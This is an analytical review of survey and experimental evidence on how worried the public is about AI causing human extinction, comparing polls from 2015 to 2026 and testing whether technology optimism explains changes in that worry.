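If researchers randomly assign half of their respondents to see stories about the successes of vaccines and clean water, both halves start out about equally anxious, educated and optimistic. If their levels of worry then differ by more than chance would explain, the stories must be the cause, though they may have worked by putting people in a good mood rather than by making them more optimistic about technology.

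An experiment like this would need a very large sample. Suppose the stories raised technology optimism by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of optimism lowered worry by 0.2 standard deviations. Worry would then fall by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each half of the sample.

A panel survey, which reinterviews the same people, is more practical. Researchers could take people who were equally worried in the first year and check whether the optimists among them had become less worried by the second. They could also check whether the most worried people had become less optimistic. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as temperament. But an event between the interviews could still change both attitudes, and some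 apparent changes would be noise.

### Reading about catastrophe

The largest experiments on fear of AI catastrophe varied what people read about AI, not how they felt about technology. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific between February and June 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain.

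Respondents in the treatment groups saw five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

Respondents then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses (69) that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance.

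| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
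| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 6% of the length of the five-point scale and 3% of the ten-point one. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. The one sign of a fall, in the second experiment, did not reappear in the third. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings about catastrophe could still draw funding or regulators' attention away from present harms, a possibility this kind of experiment can't test.

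Hoes and Gilardi found that existential and immediate risks formed separate factors, meaning that people did not treat them as a single danger. Yet on the five-point scales, headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of immediate harm about half to two-thirds as much as they raised ratings of existential harm. This spillover is clear only in the first experiment, but it suggests that alarming news may also have some effect on how people feel about AI in general.

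The experiments show that reading about catastrophe can raise fear of it, at least for a few minutes, but not whether optimism protects against that fear. In their article, Hoes and Gilardi report average effects without comparing people who had different attitudes beforehand, and none of the 19 outcomes they list concerns technology in general.

The group that read about AI's benefits comes closest to a test of whether optimism lowers worry, although the headlines would have raised hopes for AI rather than for technology in general. The article's regression results are for the existential-risk headlines, but Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers could check whether good news about AI reduced fear of extinction.

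*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* reports an experiment in which learning about social media where AI agents talk to one another made people see AI as more of an existential threat, especially if they used AI heavily. This gives some reason to doubt that people comfortable with technology will be unmoved by alarming news about AI, though heavy users aren't necessarily optimists.

### An evening at Harvard

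Hearing the case that AI could cause human extinction in person might change people's minds more than headlines do. Kestin and Soares asked attendees the same questions before and after a roughly hour-long event in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. He then discussed his case with Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience.

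Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them, and 54 did not change them. The 15 people who had known little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

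The survey had no control group. People's estimates probably would not have risen this much in an hour on their own, so the evening likely had some effect, but the arguments may not have caused the whole increase. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous. Asking a similar audience the same questions before and after a talk on another subject would show how much estimates change just because people answer twice.

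The result also comes from people who chose to attend a talk about extinction, and about half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about technology in general, so we don't know whether optimists were harder to persuade. The difference between newcomers and experts suggests that future experiments should measure familiarity with the arguments as well as optimism, because optimists who have already heard the arguments could seem resistant to them.

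### When technology attitudes made no difference

A German experiment tested whether general attitudes to technology affect how people react to AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 members of an online panel, matched to the population on age, gender, region and education. The experiment was about deliberation, in which members of the public discuss a political issue together.

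Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running such a discussion, like summarising arguments or checking facts. An AI would do three of the tasks, chosen at random, and a human would do the other three. People were less willing to take part when an AI did the task than when a human did it (by 0.30 points), and they expected a worse discussion (by 0.29 points).

The researchers measured perceived benefits of technology with statements such as that it "helps me manage my time more effectively", and perceived risks with statements about stress, distraction and worse face-to-face contact. None of the statements mentioned AI. The table shows how much the reaction to AI, compared with the reaction to a human, changed for each extra point on each attitude scale. Negative numbers mean a worse reaction to AI.

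| Attitude | Willingness to take part | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Technology benefits my daily life | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Technology harms my daily life | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AI has benefits for society | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| AI has risks for society | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| AI can have human qualities, such as humour | +0.10 | +0.12 |

Having AI do the task lowered willingness to take part by about 0.13 points among people one standard deviation below average in perceived AI risk, and by about 0.47 points among people one standard deviation above average. The same comparison for technology's benefits showed no difference, and the 95% interval rules out one larger than about 0.11 points.

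This is weaker evidence than it looks that only attitudes to AI matter, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch included all the attitudes in the same model. If optimism about technology affects people's reactions by shaping their opinions of AI, controlling for those opinions could hide the effect. A model with only the technology scales would show whether optimists react differently overall.

The outcome also didn't measure worry about catastrophe. Someone can refuse to let AI summarise their arguments because they want another person to listen. Only the tasks were assigned at random, not the attitudes, so the experiment can't show that thinking AI is risky causes the worse reaction.

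The data could still help with the question about catastrophe. The same people answered questions about what technology does for their lives and completed an AI risk scale covering five areas, one of which is existential threats. The article uses the whole scale, but its data are public, so someone could calculate the correlation for existential threats alone.

### The same question, years apart

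Polls repeated with new samples can show whether the public has become more worried, but not which people changed their minds. If the share who are worried rises from 44% to 55%, it could be that 11% of people became worried and nobody stopped being worried, or that 30% became worried and 19% stopped.

In April 2015, the Monmouth University Poll asked 1,005 US adults how worried they were that AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race, and 44% were very or somewhat worried. That share had risen to 55% by January 2023, according to the Monmouth University Poll (2023). Both telephone polls used random samples and the same wording. Allowing for weighting, the margin of error on the 11-point rise is about ±8 points, so the rise is probably real but could be small.

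Responses were less steady when YouGov asked about concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of 20,810 US adults were very or somewhat concerned. That share was 36% in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reports, then 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, according to YouGov (2025). The fall after 2023 is too large to be chance, but the evidence for a rise in 2025 is borderline. Comparing only the 2023 and June 2025 polls would miss most of this movement.

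Most other polls can't extend either series, because their questions differ too much. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 22% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% within ten. A YouGov poll from the same month had asked about extinction without a deadline, and 44% called it very or somewhat likely. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that year found that 61% agreed AI threatens humanity, according to Business Insider. Public opinion can't have changed fast enough to explain these differences.

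### September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called for slower development of advanced AI. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), an Anadolu Agency report in The Express Tribune, describes a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults from 13 to 15 September. In the poll, 17% said AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% saw a moderate one. About half thought AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

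Days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, which need not mean extinction. The 73% figure for concern about human survival came from the Quinnipiac University Poll at the end of the month. Its question was about whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is a weaker claim than that they would cause extinction. Roser (2026) quotes the question in full in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

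Some of the 73% were probably thinking of people misusing AI. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting autonomously.

In an AP-NORC poll published in October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Like other questions about priorities, this one doesn't measure how likely people think a catastrophe is.

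The next table lists the questions about extinction, destruction or human survival. It includes a poll of registered voters described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

| Date | Source | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth University Poll | Worried about a threat to the human race's existence | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | Same question | 55% |
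| April 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Late 2024 | MarketingProfs, on YouGov's poll | Same question | 36% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | Same question | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | Same question | 43% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
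| September 2026 | The Express Tribune, on Politico's poll | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Only the Monmouth pair and the four YouGov results are trends. The closest match between different pollsters is Monmouth's 2023 question and Quinnipiac's. Both describe a threat to survival, offer similar answer options and come from telephone polls, so the gap between 55% and 73% probably reflects some real increase. The size of that increase is unclear because the word "potentially" makes Quinnipiac's statement easier to accept.

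The September polls can't show how much of the worry the warnings caused. Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure for its survival question. It did repeat a question about AI's effect on people's daily lives, and 53% expected more harm than good, little changed from 55% in March. If the warnings raised fear of extinction, they didn't make people noticeably more pessimistic about daily life. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, catastrophe headlines similarly had no consistent effect on how likely people thought immediate harms were.

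A longer series also suggests that everyday and catastrophic worry can move separately. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2023, and 52% again in June 2026, with almost no change in between. YouGov's extinction question fell and rose over part of that period. (Pew's figure for 2021 was only 37%, but as Roser notes, Pew worded the question slightly differently that year.)

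Roser leaves out opt-in polls such as YouGov's. Comparing one opt-in poll with another from the same company removes some of the bias, but only if the same kinds of people keep signing up.

### Could falling optimism explain the rise?

If technology optimism lowers worry, worry should rise when the public becomes less optimistic. To test this, researchers need to repeat a question about technology in general alongside one about extinction. Monmouth's polls come close, but their technology question is about how much people rely on computers and technology, which measures use and dependence more than optimism.

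In 2015, people who relied on technology more were less worried about human existence.

| Reliance on technology | Share of the public, 2015 | Worried about human existence, 2015 | Share of the public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 37% | 36% | 47% |
| Some | 32% | 46% | 31% |
| Not much | 21% | 51% | 17% |
| Not at all | 10% | 56% | 5% |

The correlation between reliance and worry is about −0.14, similar in size to many of the correlations between technology optimism and everyday worries. Education may explain roughly half of it, because graduates relied on technology more and were much less worried (28%, compared with 54% of people with a high school education or less).

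By 2023 more people relied on technology a great deal. If each group had stayed as worried as it was in 2015, the total would have been

0.47 × 36% + 0.31 × 46% + 0.17 × 51% + 0.05 × 56% ≈ 43%.

Changes in reliance would have lowered worry by about a point, but it rose by 11, so they can't explain the rise. Opinions about AI's effects don't explain it either, because they barely changed. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good to society was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, and the share expecting it to hurt quality of life rose only from 54% to 56%.

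People who rely on technology may still have been less worried than others in 2023. Among adults under 35, the share who relied on technology a great deal rose from 43% to 71%, while worry rose only from 42% to 46%. Among people aged 55 and over, reliance barely changed, but worry rose from 49% to 61%. This fits the idea that familiarity with technology limits worry. However, each change in worry has a margin of error of at least ±10 points, and the two age groups differ in many other ways.

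The same reasoning applies to optimism itself. If an average change in optimism caused the whole change in worry, then, in standard deviations,

change in worry = effect of optimism × change in optimism.

The rise in worry from 44% to 55% in Monmouth's polls is a shift of about 0.28 standard deviations, assuming that worry follows a bell-shaped distribution. The strongest of the rough estimates for the link between technology optimism and fear of catastrophe is −0.17. Even if that link were entirely causal, optimism would have had to fall by about 1.6 standard deviations (0.28/0.17) to produce this rise. In a country where 62% of people start out positive about technology, a fall that large would leave only about 10% positive.

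In early 2026, YouGov found that 62% of Americans thought technology had affected their own lives positively, while 11% thought the effect had been negative. While 77% said computers had been good for society, only 29% said the same of AI. People can evidently view technology positively without viewing AI the same way.

The differences by political group support the same conclusion. YouGov found that fear of extinction rose among liberals but not among conservatives between 2023 and September 2026, so falling optimism could explain the change only if optimism had fallen almost entirely among liberals.

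These results don't rule out a link between optimism and worry at the individual level. Suppose worry rose from 36% to 47% among optimists and from 56% to 67% among skeptics. Optimism would explain none of the increase, but worry would be 20 points lower among optimists in both years.

YouGov's 2026 survey could be a starting point for measuring that gap. The same 2,177 people rated technology's effect on their lives and said whether they feared that a technology would end the human race, although YouGov's article doesn't compare the two answers. Since 62% were positive and 41% were concerned, about 25% would be both if the two attitudes were unrelated. A much smaller share would mean that optimists worry less than other respondents. A repeat survey would need to ask about AI by name and would preferably question the same people a year later.
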